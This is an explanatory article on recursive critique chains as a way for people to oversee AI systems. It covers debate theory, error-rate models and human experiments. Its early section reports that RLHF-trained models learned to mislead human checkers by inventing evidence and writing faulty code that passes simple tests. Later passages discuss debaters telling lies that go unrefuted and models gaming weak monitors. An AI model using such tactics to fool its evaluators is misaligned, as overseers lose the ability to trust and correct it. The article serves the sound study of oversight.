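# Critiques of critiques as a way to oversee AI systems

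## What a critique of a critique is and why it was proposed

A critique of a critique is a written assessment of another assessment, such as a scientist's reply to a referee's report. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, critiques of critiques were proposed as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot judge directly. A person who cannot tell whether a long proof is right may still be able to tell whether a criticism of it is fair. If the criticism is also too hard to assess, someone can criticise it, and the person can judge that second criticism instead. The proposal depends on each critique being easier to judge than what it criticises, and on the judgement of the final critique leading to a correct verdict on the original work.

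The *output* is the original piece of work, such as an answer with its reasoning, a proof, or a program. A *critique*, or C1, is a written assessment that names flaws in one or more outputs or defends their correctness. A critique of a critique, or C2, assesses C1s, and a third-order critique, or C3, assesses C2s. The *judge*, a person in some studies and a model in others, gives the final verdict that the overseer relies on.

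### Training on human judgment

Developers use human judgments to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they think is better. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training favors correct answers only to the extent that people pick them, so if people prefer wrong answers that read well, it pushes the model towards such answers.

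*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could check a model's work before and after RLHF. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward model, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tended to try. The models were small, and people could determine the right answers when given enough time. The study's answer key came from panels and test suites produced without a time limit, but checking thousands of labels that carefully would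 be too expensive.

People's preferences can also be less firm than the method assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and justify each choice. On some trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed the switch 91% of the time, and some fluently defended choices they had not made. Their original choices may still have been sound, but a confident written reason guarantees little about the judgment behind it, which is a problem for a method that consists of written reasons.

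*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways around such limits, so that limited judges can supervise systems whose work they could not assess unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two standard definitions, which stress different limits. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of a small amount of human oversight. Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. By October 2026 the shortage of attention was already acute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported that AI wrote 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

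The shortage of ability is harder to plan for. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, wrote that people could still read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods would no longer work the same way once they could not. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes the difficulty to the loss of ground truth. Overseers can correct the training and try again only if they can see that an output is bad.

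### A short proof at every level

Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove that if *a* and *b* are two different real numbers with *a*² − *a* = *b*² − *b*, then *a* + *b* = 1. The system returns this output:

1. Let *a* and *b* be different real numbers with *a*² − *a* = *b*² − *b*.
2. Then *a*² − *b*² = *a* − *b*.
3. The left side factors, so (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *a* − *b*.
4. Dividing both sides by *a* − *b* gives *a* + *b* = 1.

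A critic writes a C1 arguing that the proof fails because line 4 divides by *a* − *b*, which is zero when *a* = *b*. The C1 gives *a* = *b* = 3 as a counterexample, since that pair satisfies the equation but *a* + *b* is 6. A second critic replies in a C2 that line 1 requires *a* and *b* to be different, so the division is safe and the counterexample doesn't apply. Someone writing a C3 confirms that line 1 and the original question both say "different", and that nothing between lines 1 and 4 changes *a* or *b*. The C2 is therefore correct, and the judge accepts the proof.

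Looking back at the question matters because, if the question had covered all real numbers, the system would have added the word "different" just to make its proof work, and the first critic would have been right to complain.

Each level takes less work to judge than the one below it. Judging the output means following the algebra line by line, judging the C1 means thinking about one division, and judging the C2 means looking for one word. But the question also gets narrower, and the C3 settles only whether one complaint holds up. If the first critic had overlooked a real mistake in line 3, nobody higher up would have had a reason to look there. A chain can therefore reject a bad objection with very little work and still pass a bad proof.

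### From reward modeling to recursive critique

The idea of using AI to help people judge AI predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, based a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For work that people cannot evaluate alone, they proposed *recursive reward modeling*. Developers first train an agent on a task that people can judge. That agent then helps people judge the next one, which does a harder task, and so on. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for instance, developers would first train assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The paper also imagined one agent proposing how to split an evaluation into parts while another criticises the split for what it leaves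 out.

Leike and colleagues also named an exception to their assumption. A yes-or-no answer is no easier to check than the question was to answer, unless it comes with an explanation. The same holds for critiques. If C1 is only "this proof is wrong", the next reader has to check the whole proof again, but if C1 points to line 4, they only have to check that line. They left open whether each assistant's mistakes would grow into larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train, or whether developers could arrange the training so that errors die out.

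In a later post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike gave everyday evidence for the assumption. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours and reviewing it takes about twelve, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time, though they could agree and be wrong. Leike conceded that some things, such as a signature, are easier to make than to check. He added that work an adversary has designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and that rewriting a piece of code may be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

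Critiques came into AI oversight with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, for which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to find faults in summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The method assumes that confirming a fault is easier than finding it, but the study's data on this are less encouraging. Labelers who ranked critiques by helpfulness agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves. Summaries are not very hard to judge, so neither the gain in flaws found nor the agreement rate settles what would happen on difficult work. The researchers also warned that a misleading critique of a good output may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Their proposed next steps included assistants that help to train assistants,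 such as "critiquers of critiquers".

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose two hypotheses in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. (The lead author, Xueru Wen, is not the Jiaxin Wen who led the 2024 study of RLHF.) The first is that a critique of a critique (C2) can be easier than the critique itself. The second is that this holds recursively, so that a critique of a C2 (C3) is easier than the C2. They argue from the older principle that if verifying is easier than generating, and writing a critique is a kind of generating, then verifying a critique should be easier than writing one. They offer two analogies. Someone reviewing a critique of a mathematical proof starts with the key steps already marked, and a manager can evaluate subordinates' assessments without going through every detail.

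The inference is only as strong as the principle, which Leike and colleagues claimed for many tasks but not all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case where the principle may fail. Suppose a safety assessment depends partly on how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly working against its overseers). Experts may disagree about that judgment, and splitting the assessment into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Someone reading a critique of the assessment may face another judgment call of the same kind. The dispute over the proof was easier to judge because it came down to one word in the text.

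### The formal protocol

Wen and colleagues specify what each participant reads and writes. Their protocol uses pairs at every level below the top. *Q* is the question, *T* is a written line of reasoning, and *A* is an answer.

| Level | What its author reads | What its author writes | Pieces of work behind one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, R(Q) | The question | T⁰, A⁰ | 1 |
| C1(Q, R₁, R₂) | The question and two outputs | T¹, A¹ | 3 |
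| C2(Q, R₁, R₂, C1₁, C1₂) | The question, both outputs and two C1s | T², A² | 5 |
| Cn | The question and the pair at every level below | Tⁿ, Aⁿ | 2n + 1 |

An important difference from the worked proof is that every level of the protocol ends in an answer to the original question, so the author of a C2 does more than judge who argued better. In one sample from the annotators' guidelines, the question is which of four options fails to illustrate the value of traditional crafts. One respondent chose A and the other B. Both critics preferred B, because the passage mentions kitchen pottery and option B mentions medical pottery. An example of a good C2 in the guidelines accepts B for that reason but adds that one critic's case against option A is weak. The guidelines' example of a bad C2 says only that both critics are right.

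Annotators may side with either party, with both, or with neither and argue for an answer that nobody at a lower level gave. This freedom distinguishes the protocol from AI debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a judge. It also makes results harder to interpret. A C2 annotator sees the question and both outputs, so a capable one can ignore the critiques and solve the problem afresh. A correct answer at that level therefore does not by itself prove that the annotator reached it by judging the critiques.

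### Three activities under one name

Researchers also use "critique of critique" to mean checking a single critique's claims, rather than choosing an answer after reading rival critiques as in this protocol. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on such a task, called "helpfulness", in which the model is given a question, an answer and a critique and decides whether the critique is valid and useful. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) goes further with a method that breaks a critique into small units of information and grades its quality against set criteria. This kind of checking produces a verdict on the critique but may leave the original question unanswered.

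Researchers also critique critiques to score and train critics. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024), several models go through a response sentence by sentence and list its flaws, each with a location, a severity and a suggested fix. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then re-checks every entry and sorts it into one of seven categories. This process is meant to produce better critics, and it doesn't need a final judge to choose an answer.

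Choosing an answer and checking a critique's claims differ most clearly when a critic is right for the wrong reason. Suppose the proof above did contain a slip in line 3, but the critic still complained only about the division in line 4. The critic would be right that the proof is wrong, but its stated reason would be false. Someone choosing an answer could choose correctly by siding with this critic, while someone checking the claims should reject the critique. Rewarding only the verdict in training would teach the critic to keep making the false complaint. *RealCritic* (2025) finds this fault in an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, which rates a critique as good whenever its verdict on the solution is correct. *RealCritic* instead grades a critique by whether it leads to a better solution.

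### Easier, or more accurate?

A higher-level critique can be easier to do without giving a more accurate verdict, though "easier" is often used to mean both. Wen and colleagues recorded accuracy, the minutes people took and their confidence on a five-point scale. Time and confidence are evidence of ease, but they can mislead about accuracy. A reader who sees two critics agree may finish quickly and feel sure but be wrong. In the 2024 study of RLHF, people became more confident in their mistakes after the model was trained on human approval.

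Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to ease. A C2 author can draw on four other pieces of work, so a better verdict may reflect the extra labour and not the structure of the chain. Wen and colleagues therefore compare the chain with *equal-effort voting*, which spends the same labour on more judgments at a lower level and takes the majority. For example, they compare one C2 with a vote among five independent outputs. A cruder baseline, *naive voting*, takes the majority of all the earlier answers in the chain and adds no analysis. In their experiments, people's accuracy generally rose at higher levels of the chain, while models judging models mostly gained little.

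## Theory: when judging a critique is easier than judging the work

Judging a critique can be easier than judging the work only if the critic has already done part of the job. One reason to expect this is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but very little effort to check. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, puts such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a Sudoku, the question is whether the puzzle has a solution, and the evidence is the completed grid.

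### From a search to a local check

Similarly, finding a mistake is harder than checking a reported one. A reader looking for a mistake in a long proof has to go through all of it and consider several ways each step might fail, but can check a reported mistake, like the one alleged in the short proof, in one place.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared judging a critique with judging the work itself on research-level mathematics problems. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judge whole solutions and, separately, single proposed errors with the solution in view. They scored both tasks by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random bad case and a random good case in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

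Those scores cover different items, so part of the gap could arise because some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss. Comparing methods on the whole task avoids this problem. Nie and colleagues had the model split each solution into smaller and smaller parts, look for errors in every part, and then check each proposed error. With the threshold set to lose at most 5% of valid solutions, this method rejected 58% of the invalid ones, compared with 36% for a vote among repeated judgments of the whole solution. Extra votes eventually stopped helping, which suggests that the gain came at least partly from the easier question and not just from more computation.

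Someone checking a claimed error must judge whether it exists and whether it is serious. They can usually judge the first by reading only the relevant part of the work, but the second may depend on the whole argument, since a false lemma does no harm if nothing later uses it.

One example is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but a report of no flaws is a claim about every place where a flaw could be, and it gives the reader no example to check. Nie and colleagues score a solution by its most convincing error, so a solution with no proposed errors scores zero and passes. Passing is weak evidence that a solution is valid when valid solutions are rare. Suppose one candidate in 20 is valid, and a checker rejects 60% of the invalid candidates and 5% of the valid ones. Eight of every nine candidates that pass are then invalid. Nie and colleagues also ran their method on 11 OpenAI preprints and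 found mistakes in every one, all of which OpenAI's internal models had missed.

A critic's failure to find a flaw is evidence that the work is sound when there is good reason to think the critic would have found a flaw if one existed. A critic who checks every line of a four-line proof and finds no error provides good evidence that the proof is correct. For longer work, the reader has to trust that the critic was skilled and motivated enough to find any flaws.

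### Every objection has an answer

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked what a limited judge could learn from critics who never miss anything. A person may not notice a subtle flaw in an answer, so they imagined a system that points out flaws. A claimed flaw may also be too hard for the person to judge, and the claim may have flaws of its own that someone else must point out. They proposed a debate between two AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to any sequence in which each statement attacks the one before it.

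Under this logic, a piece of work is acceptable if every objection to it has an answer that survives further objection. Logicians write "for every" as ∀ and "there is" as ∃. Let *q* be the question, *x* the output, *y* an objection to it and *z* a reply to the objection, and let *H* be the judge's final verdict. With one round of objection and reply, the output is acceptable when

∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*).

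In the short proof about *a* and *b*, *y* is the objection that line 4 divides by zero, and *z* is the reply that line 1 requires *a* and *b* to be different. A full test would go through every possible *y*. This is unnecessary if the critic always raises the most damaging objection, because if that one has a good answer, so do the others.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure of Bali after Bob's first statement, then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply. The exchange should therefore continue until a player has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, however confident the judge already feels. A critique chain with a fixed number of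 levels has no such stopping rule, so there may be a good reply to its last critique that nobody wrote.

To find out how much such exchanges could settle, Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time program. Each extra statement lets the judge answer questions one level higher in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes that begins with P, the questions a computer can answer by itself in polynomial time. A critique chain fits the same pattern if C1 attacks the output and C2 defends it.

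| Statements the judge hears | Matching stage of a critique chain | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge answers alone | *H*(*q*) | P |
| 1 | Output | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP, also written Σ₁P |
| 2 | Output, C1 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| 3 | Output, C1, C2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*) | Σ₃P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | A chain with no fixed depth | Alternating ∃ and ∀ throughout | PSPACE |

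PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists generally believe that the classes are all different. If they are, each further statement lets the same judge settle harder questions.

A judge can settle a dispute about the number of primes in a range without counting them. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are among all the numbers up to 100 binary digits long, which are far too many to go through. She also states how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range, which determines how many are in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds the range contains a single number, and the judge, who has only had to do some additions, tests whether it is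 prime.

The number of rounds in this example grows with the size of the question. A chain that always stops at C3 stays at a fixed level of the hierarchy, Σ₄P, so the PSPACE result does not apply to it.

### Perfect players and a reliable last step

The hierarchy result assumes that both players play optimally and that the judge gets the final step right. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that a much stronger player may be able to tell lies its opponent cannot refute. They hope real debates will work because lying is harder than refuting a lie, a claim they presented as something to test. Obfuscated arguments directly threaten that claim, because in them an honest player knows that a statement is false but cannot locate the flaw.

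The 2018 result also assumes the honest player has unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest player might then win only by a brute-force search that no real model could carry out. They designed protocols in which the honest player needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments stays constant as the task grows. The protocols require models to write out reasoning that people could check with enough time and care, which may not be possible for work that depends on intuition or on methods people don't understand.

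A small experiment by Irving and colleagues tested debate with a fallible judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players who could see the whole image argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge was 59.4% accurate when it saw random pixels and 88.9% accurate after a debate. The players chose their moves by searching thousands of continuations with full access to the judge, so they played well. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated where the judge was weak, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules probably contributed, because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the blank spot that would have ruled out an 8.

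The protocol of Wen and colleagues also departs from these assumptions because nobody in it has the job of finding the best objection. Two people or models write C1s independently, and both may side with the same wrong output. The theorem concerns what a judge of fixed ability can settle after hearing more statements. It doesn't show that a C2 is easier to write or judge than a C1. The theorem is therefore only an encouraging analogy for the two hypotheses that Wen and colleagues propose.

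### Is checking really easier?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the claim that checking work is generally easier than producing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, to this point. If solutions are generally easy to check, people can delegate difficult work, including AI safety work, and reject what isn't good enough.

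Wentworth's counterexample to the principle that checking is easier than solving is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. The principle looks obvious because the examples behind it, such as puzzles and equations, are problems people already know are easy to check. Those examples are little evidence about other problems. A buyer can see a chair's colour at once but may need months to discover that it causes back pain.

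Defenders reply that an overseer seldom has to judge an arbitrary program, because the overseer can ask for one that obviously halts and send back anything unclear. This works less well against an adversary who hides a trick in the program, but a critic may help. Confirming a reported security hole is often easy, even though it is very hard to establish that a large program has none. If the critic's explanation is hard to follow, the critic can prove the hole exists by exploiting it.

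The disagreement is then about how many flaws remain hard to recognise after someone has pointed them out. Sceptics cite jury trials, in which lawyers expose the weaknesses in each other's cases and juries still sometimes reach the wrong verdict. They add that people would rarely notice such flaws even if they were common, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. In software, someone can settle such cases by running the attack. Arguments about whether a business plan is wise or an AI system is safe often have no equivalent test, so the defenders' reply is weaker there.

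Another objection is that a second critic may need to know as much as the first. In the short proof, the complaint about line 4 was convincing until someone read line 1. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar case with a model as judge. The judge found no error in three runs when given only an answer, but flagged the answer when also given three source passages.

One remedy is to make the critic name the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice having to do this in a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. She thereby accepts everything before that mistake, and if her objection fails, she cannot move on to another line. This rule would have ended the argument over the short proof early. A critic who names line 4 as the first mistake has accepted that the numbers are different, as stated in line 1, and can no longer offer *a* = *b* = 3 as a counterexample.

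Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge needs to read. They consider a computation with many small steps, each combining two earlier values. One player writes down the result of every step. The other, the critic, either accepts the computation or points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location, the claimed result and the two inputs, and checks only that step. For a computation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. This shifts the work of reading everything from the judge to the critic, which helps if critics are AI systems that are cheap to run and judges are busy people. The protocol also relies on each step depending on only two earlier values. A judgment that weighs many pieces of evidence together may not divide into such small steps.

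The protocol does not catch a flaw that nobody mentions. If the second player points to the wrong step, the judge finds that step correct and accepts a false result. Critique chains share this weakness unless whoever writes a C2 searches the outputs for flaws from scratch, which the chain was supposed to make unnecessary. A partial remedy is to search the work itself more thoroughly, as Nie and colleagues did by checking every part of a solution separately.

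Searching harder may not be enough when the work comes from a stronger model. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had a single checker, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, review school mathematics answers from models of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, whose remaining errors were subtler. These are single runs by a small company, and the results for the three largest models are too close to rank, but the gap between small and large is well outside the margin of error. In a related experiment, they retrained a model on corrections of answers the checker had rejected. The checker's verdicts implied an error rate of about 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

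### When errors shrink along a chain

Whether these problems outweigh the advantages of local checking depends on how often each level fixes mistakes and how often it makes new ones. Let *p* be the share of verdicts that are right at one level. The *correction rate*, *c*, is the chance that the next level fixes a wrong verdict, and the *corruption rate*, *d*, is the chance that it spoils a right one. The share of right verdicts at the next level is

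*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is larger than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* > *pd*, or equivalently *c*/*d* > *p*/(1 − *p*). The ratio of the correction rate to the corruption rate must exceed the odds that the verdict was already right.

Suppose 60% of the verdicts at the bottom level are right, and each level above fixes 30% of wrong verdicts (*c*) and spoils 10% of right ones (*d*). Accuracy rises to 66% after one level and 69.6% after two. If the rates stay the same, the gains shrink and accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + *d*), or 75%, where corrections and corruptions cancel out. If each level fixes only 5% of wrong verdicts, accuracy falls to 56% after one level and keeps falling towards one third. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy.

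Adding a level of critique helps only if it corrects more verdicts than it spoils, which gets harder as the verdicts below it improve. When 90% of those verdicts are right, a level that spoils 5% of the right ones must fix 45% of the wrong ones to break even. A level that improves a weak process can therefore make a strong one worse.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same rule for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. They estimated both rates from one round and used them to predict later rounds. The predictions matched the results closely over five rounds, across eight models and eight datasets. When a perfect verifier kept the models from replacing right answers with wrong ones, accuracy climbed towards 100%, as the formula predicts.

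Their models saw only the previous answer in each round, so there is good reason to expect the rates to stay constant. Constant rates are less likely for critique chains, because whoever writes a C3 reads everything below it, and disputes that survive two levels may be harder than average. The assumption can fail even for self-correction. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models asked to verify their own answers repeatedly caught more wrong answers but also rejected more and more right ones, and ended up breaking more answers than they fixed.

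A cautious checker can cause the same trouble in a single round. In another test by Rajput and colleagues, on harder mathematics, a stronger checker missed only about 5% of wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly 15% of the right ones. How much harm this does depends on what happens next. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) builds this into the formula. The correction rate becomes the chance of catching an error times the chance of fixing it once caught, and the corruption rate becomes the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the response to it does damage. An over-suspicious critic mostly wastes time if someone tests its complaints before acting on them, but every false alarm spoils a right answer if the next level simply adopts the critic's verdicts.

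Correlated errors do more lasting damage. Suppose that in the earlier chain, which starts at 60% accuracy and fixes 30% of wrong verdicts, half of the initial errors come from a misconception that everyone in the chain shares, so nobody ever fixes them. To fix the same 30% overall, the first level must fix 60% of the other errors. Its accuracy is still 0.66, so an overseer who measured only that level would see no difference. After that, the chain with the shared misconception improves more slowly, because a growing share of its remaining errors are ones that nobody in it can see.

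| Level | Fixes 30%, spoils 10% | Fixes 5%, spoils 10% | Fixes 30% at first, spoils 10%, half of the initial errors shared by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| One level up | 0.660 | 0.560 | 0.660 |
| Two levels up | 0.696 | 0.526 | 0.678 |
| Three levels up | 0.718 | 0.497 | 0.683 |
| Limit | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.686 |

Language models share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges gave only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one test item, but they were all wrong on 51, about 5% of the test. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so this problem may get worse as oversight becomes more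 necessary.

Choosing critics from different companies may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors on multiple-choice questions overlap more between models from the same developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tests models as judges of which response is better, finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. The second result is probably more relevant, because judging is closer to what critics in a chain do. In the 2026 tests, panels that mixed leading commercial models with openly available ones provided the most independent information.

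Oversight can also use a chain of models instead of a chain of critiques. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models each step as a game between overseer and overseen. Every step has to succeed, and the paper treats the steps as independent, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. It notes that real dependencies between steps could compound errors or dampen them. Several small steps can beat one large one, but a single step is best when the game favors the overseen model. For a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, the paper estimates success rates of 52% for debate, where guessing already gives 50%, and between 9% and 14% for three other games, including one about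 finding backdoors hidden in code.

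## Experiments: people judging people's critiques

Whether accuracy rises or falls along a chain depends on how often people correct wrong verdicts from the level below and how often they overturn right ones. Those rates can't be worked out from theory, so Wen and colleagues ran an experiment in which people did all the work, including writing everything from the outputs to the C3s. The participants had roughly similar abilities, so the experiment tests whether judging gets easier further up a chain, not whether people can supervise an author more capable than they are. The researchers examined that separately by giving the same people AI-written work.

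### Thirty-two graduates and five exams

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, 22 from science and engineering backgrounds and ten from the liberal arts. Most had worked full-time as data annotators. They answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 questions for each of five tasks:

- CET-6, an English exam for university students, with passages of 400 to 450 words. Few of the annotators had passed it.
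- Mathematics from the Gaokao, the national college entrance exam. The researchers used only the first ten multiple-choice questions of a paper, because later ones are harder.
- Chinese reading comprehension, also from the Gaokao.
- Logical, verbal and quantitative questions from the civil-service exam.
- Visual puzzles from the civil-service exam, which need no special knowledge.

The researchers assigned work at random across levels, so people working at the higher levels should have been no more capable on average than those at the lower ones. One person might answer one question, criticise two answers to another and judge two critiques of a third. Annotators had 20 minutes per question at each level, but the deadlines applied to whole batches of work, so someone could spend longer on a hard question and make up the time on others.

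The researchers gave annotators written guidelines to explain their reasons, use no outside references, and put clear reasoning ahead of getting the answer right. Annotators writing C1s had to point out errors that affected the answer and could ignore smaller ones. Annotators writing C2s and C3s also had to look for gaps in the critics' reasoning, even when they agreed with the conclusion. The researchers first tried fixed templates but dropped them after annotators complained that the templates were rigid.

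The table shows the average accuracy at each level, the annotators' confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the minutes they took. Only two tasks reached C3.

| Task | Level | Accuracy (%) | Confidence | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | Output | 49.11 | 3.07 | 18.4 |
| | C1 | 58.13 | 3.25 | 17.0 |
| | C2 | 60.94 | 3.52 | 15.8 |
| | C3 | 67.19 | 3.77 | 14.2 |
| Gaokao mathematics | Output | 66.29 | 3.20 | 14.6 |
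| | C1 | 82.50 | 3.86 | 14.6 |
| | C2 | 90.62 | 3.98 | 15.5 |
| | C3 | 93.75 | 4.03 | 14.1 |
| Gaokao Chinese | Output | 71.56 | 3.82 | 17.8 |
| | C1 | 78.65 | 4.03 | 13.9 |
| | C2 | 84.38 | 4.08 | 10.3 |
| Visual puzzles | Output | 65.00 | 3.89 | 16.7 |
| | C1 | 75.00 | 4.21 | 16.0 |
| | C2 | 79.69 | 4.31 | 15.0 |
| Civil-service questions | Output | 69.69 | 3.83 | 16.3 |
| | C1 | 84.38 | 4.03 | 15.5 |
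| | C2 | 85.94 | 4.03 | 12.6 |

Accuracy rose from outputs to C1s and again from C1s to C2s on all five tasks, with averages of 64%, 76% and 80%. C2s also took less time than C1s on four of the tasks, although their authors had two more texts to read. The exception was mathematics, where a C2 took about a minute longer than answering the question.

Confidence mostly rose too, but it was a poor guide to accuracy. People who wrote C2s were most confident about the visual puzzles, where they were right 80% of the time, and less confident about mathematics, where they were right 91% of the time.

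On mathematics, the gains shrank at each step of the chain, from 16 points to 8 to 3, much as they would if the correction and corruption rates stayed constant. On CET-6, the gains were 9, 3 and 6 points. Irregularities of that size are unsurprising with only 64 questions per task.

### Two kinds of vote

Someone who writes a C2 can draw on four earlier answers, from two outputs and two C1s, and could get a good score just by following the majority. To check for this, Wen and colleagues compared C2s with naive voting, which takes the majority answer among those four and breaks ties at random. C2s beat naive voting by between 3 and 9 points on every task, and the researchers conclude that C2s add something new.

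But naive voting is easy to beat, because it gives the outputs as much weight as the C1s, which are more accurate. On every task, the naive vote was less accurate than the average C1. In mathematics, for example, it scored 81.25% and the average C1 scored 82.50%. The same happened one level up, where the naive vote scored 87.50% on mathematics and the average C2 scored 90.62%. An overseer could beat the naive vote by copying the answer of one of the latest critiques at random, so beating it is weak evidence that anyone judged the critiques well.

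Equal-effort voting is a harder test. The labour behind one C2, five pieces of work, is also enough for a vote among five outputs, or among three C1s whose authors all read the same two outputs. One C3 takes seven pieces of work, so its rivals are a vote among seven outputs, among five C1s, or among three C2s. (The formula that Wen and colleagues print for the number of votes gives smaller numbers, but their own example for C3 matches this count.)

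Counting pieces of work is fair only if the pieces take about equally long, which they did here. On CET-6, for example, the work behind one C2 took 87 minutes in total, the C1 vote took 88, and the vote among five outputs took 92.

| Task | Vote among five outputs (%) | Vote among three C1s (%) | One C2 (%) | Lead of the C2 over the C1 vote (points) | The same lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
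| CET-6 English | 55.80 | 60.78 | 60.94 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| Gaokao mathematics | 81.81 | 86.61 | 90.62 | 4.01 | 2.6 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 79.69 | 84.38 | 84.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Visual puzzles | 78.12 | 77.08 | 79.69 | 2.61 | 1.7 |
| Civil-service questions | 83.59 | 84.90 | 85.94 | 1.04 | 0.7 |

C2s beat the vote among five outputs on all five tasks, by 4.5 points on average. Their lead over the vote among three C1s was much smaller, averaging 1.56 points, or one question out of 64. On the visual puzzles, the vote among outputs beat the vote among C1s, so the C2s' lead over the best alternative there was one question, not 1.7.

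### How much of the lead could be chance

Wen and colleagues give no error bars or significance tests. If people's true accuracy at a given level is 80%, a score from one verdict on each of 64 questions will typically miss that figure by about five points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 64). Every lead over the C1 vote is smaller than that.

The results on Chinese reading include an example of such noise. The naive vote for a C1 is a vote between the two outputs that the C1 authors read, and its score is the average accuracy of those two outputs. On this task that score was 64.84%, while outputs overall averaged 71.56%. The chain had started from a weaker pair than usual, which may be why the C2s only tied with the C1 vote.

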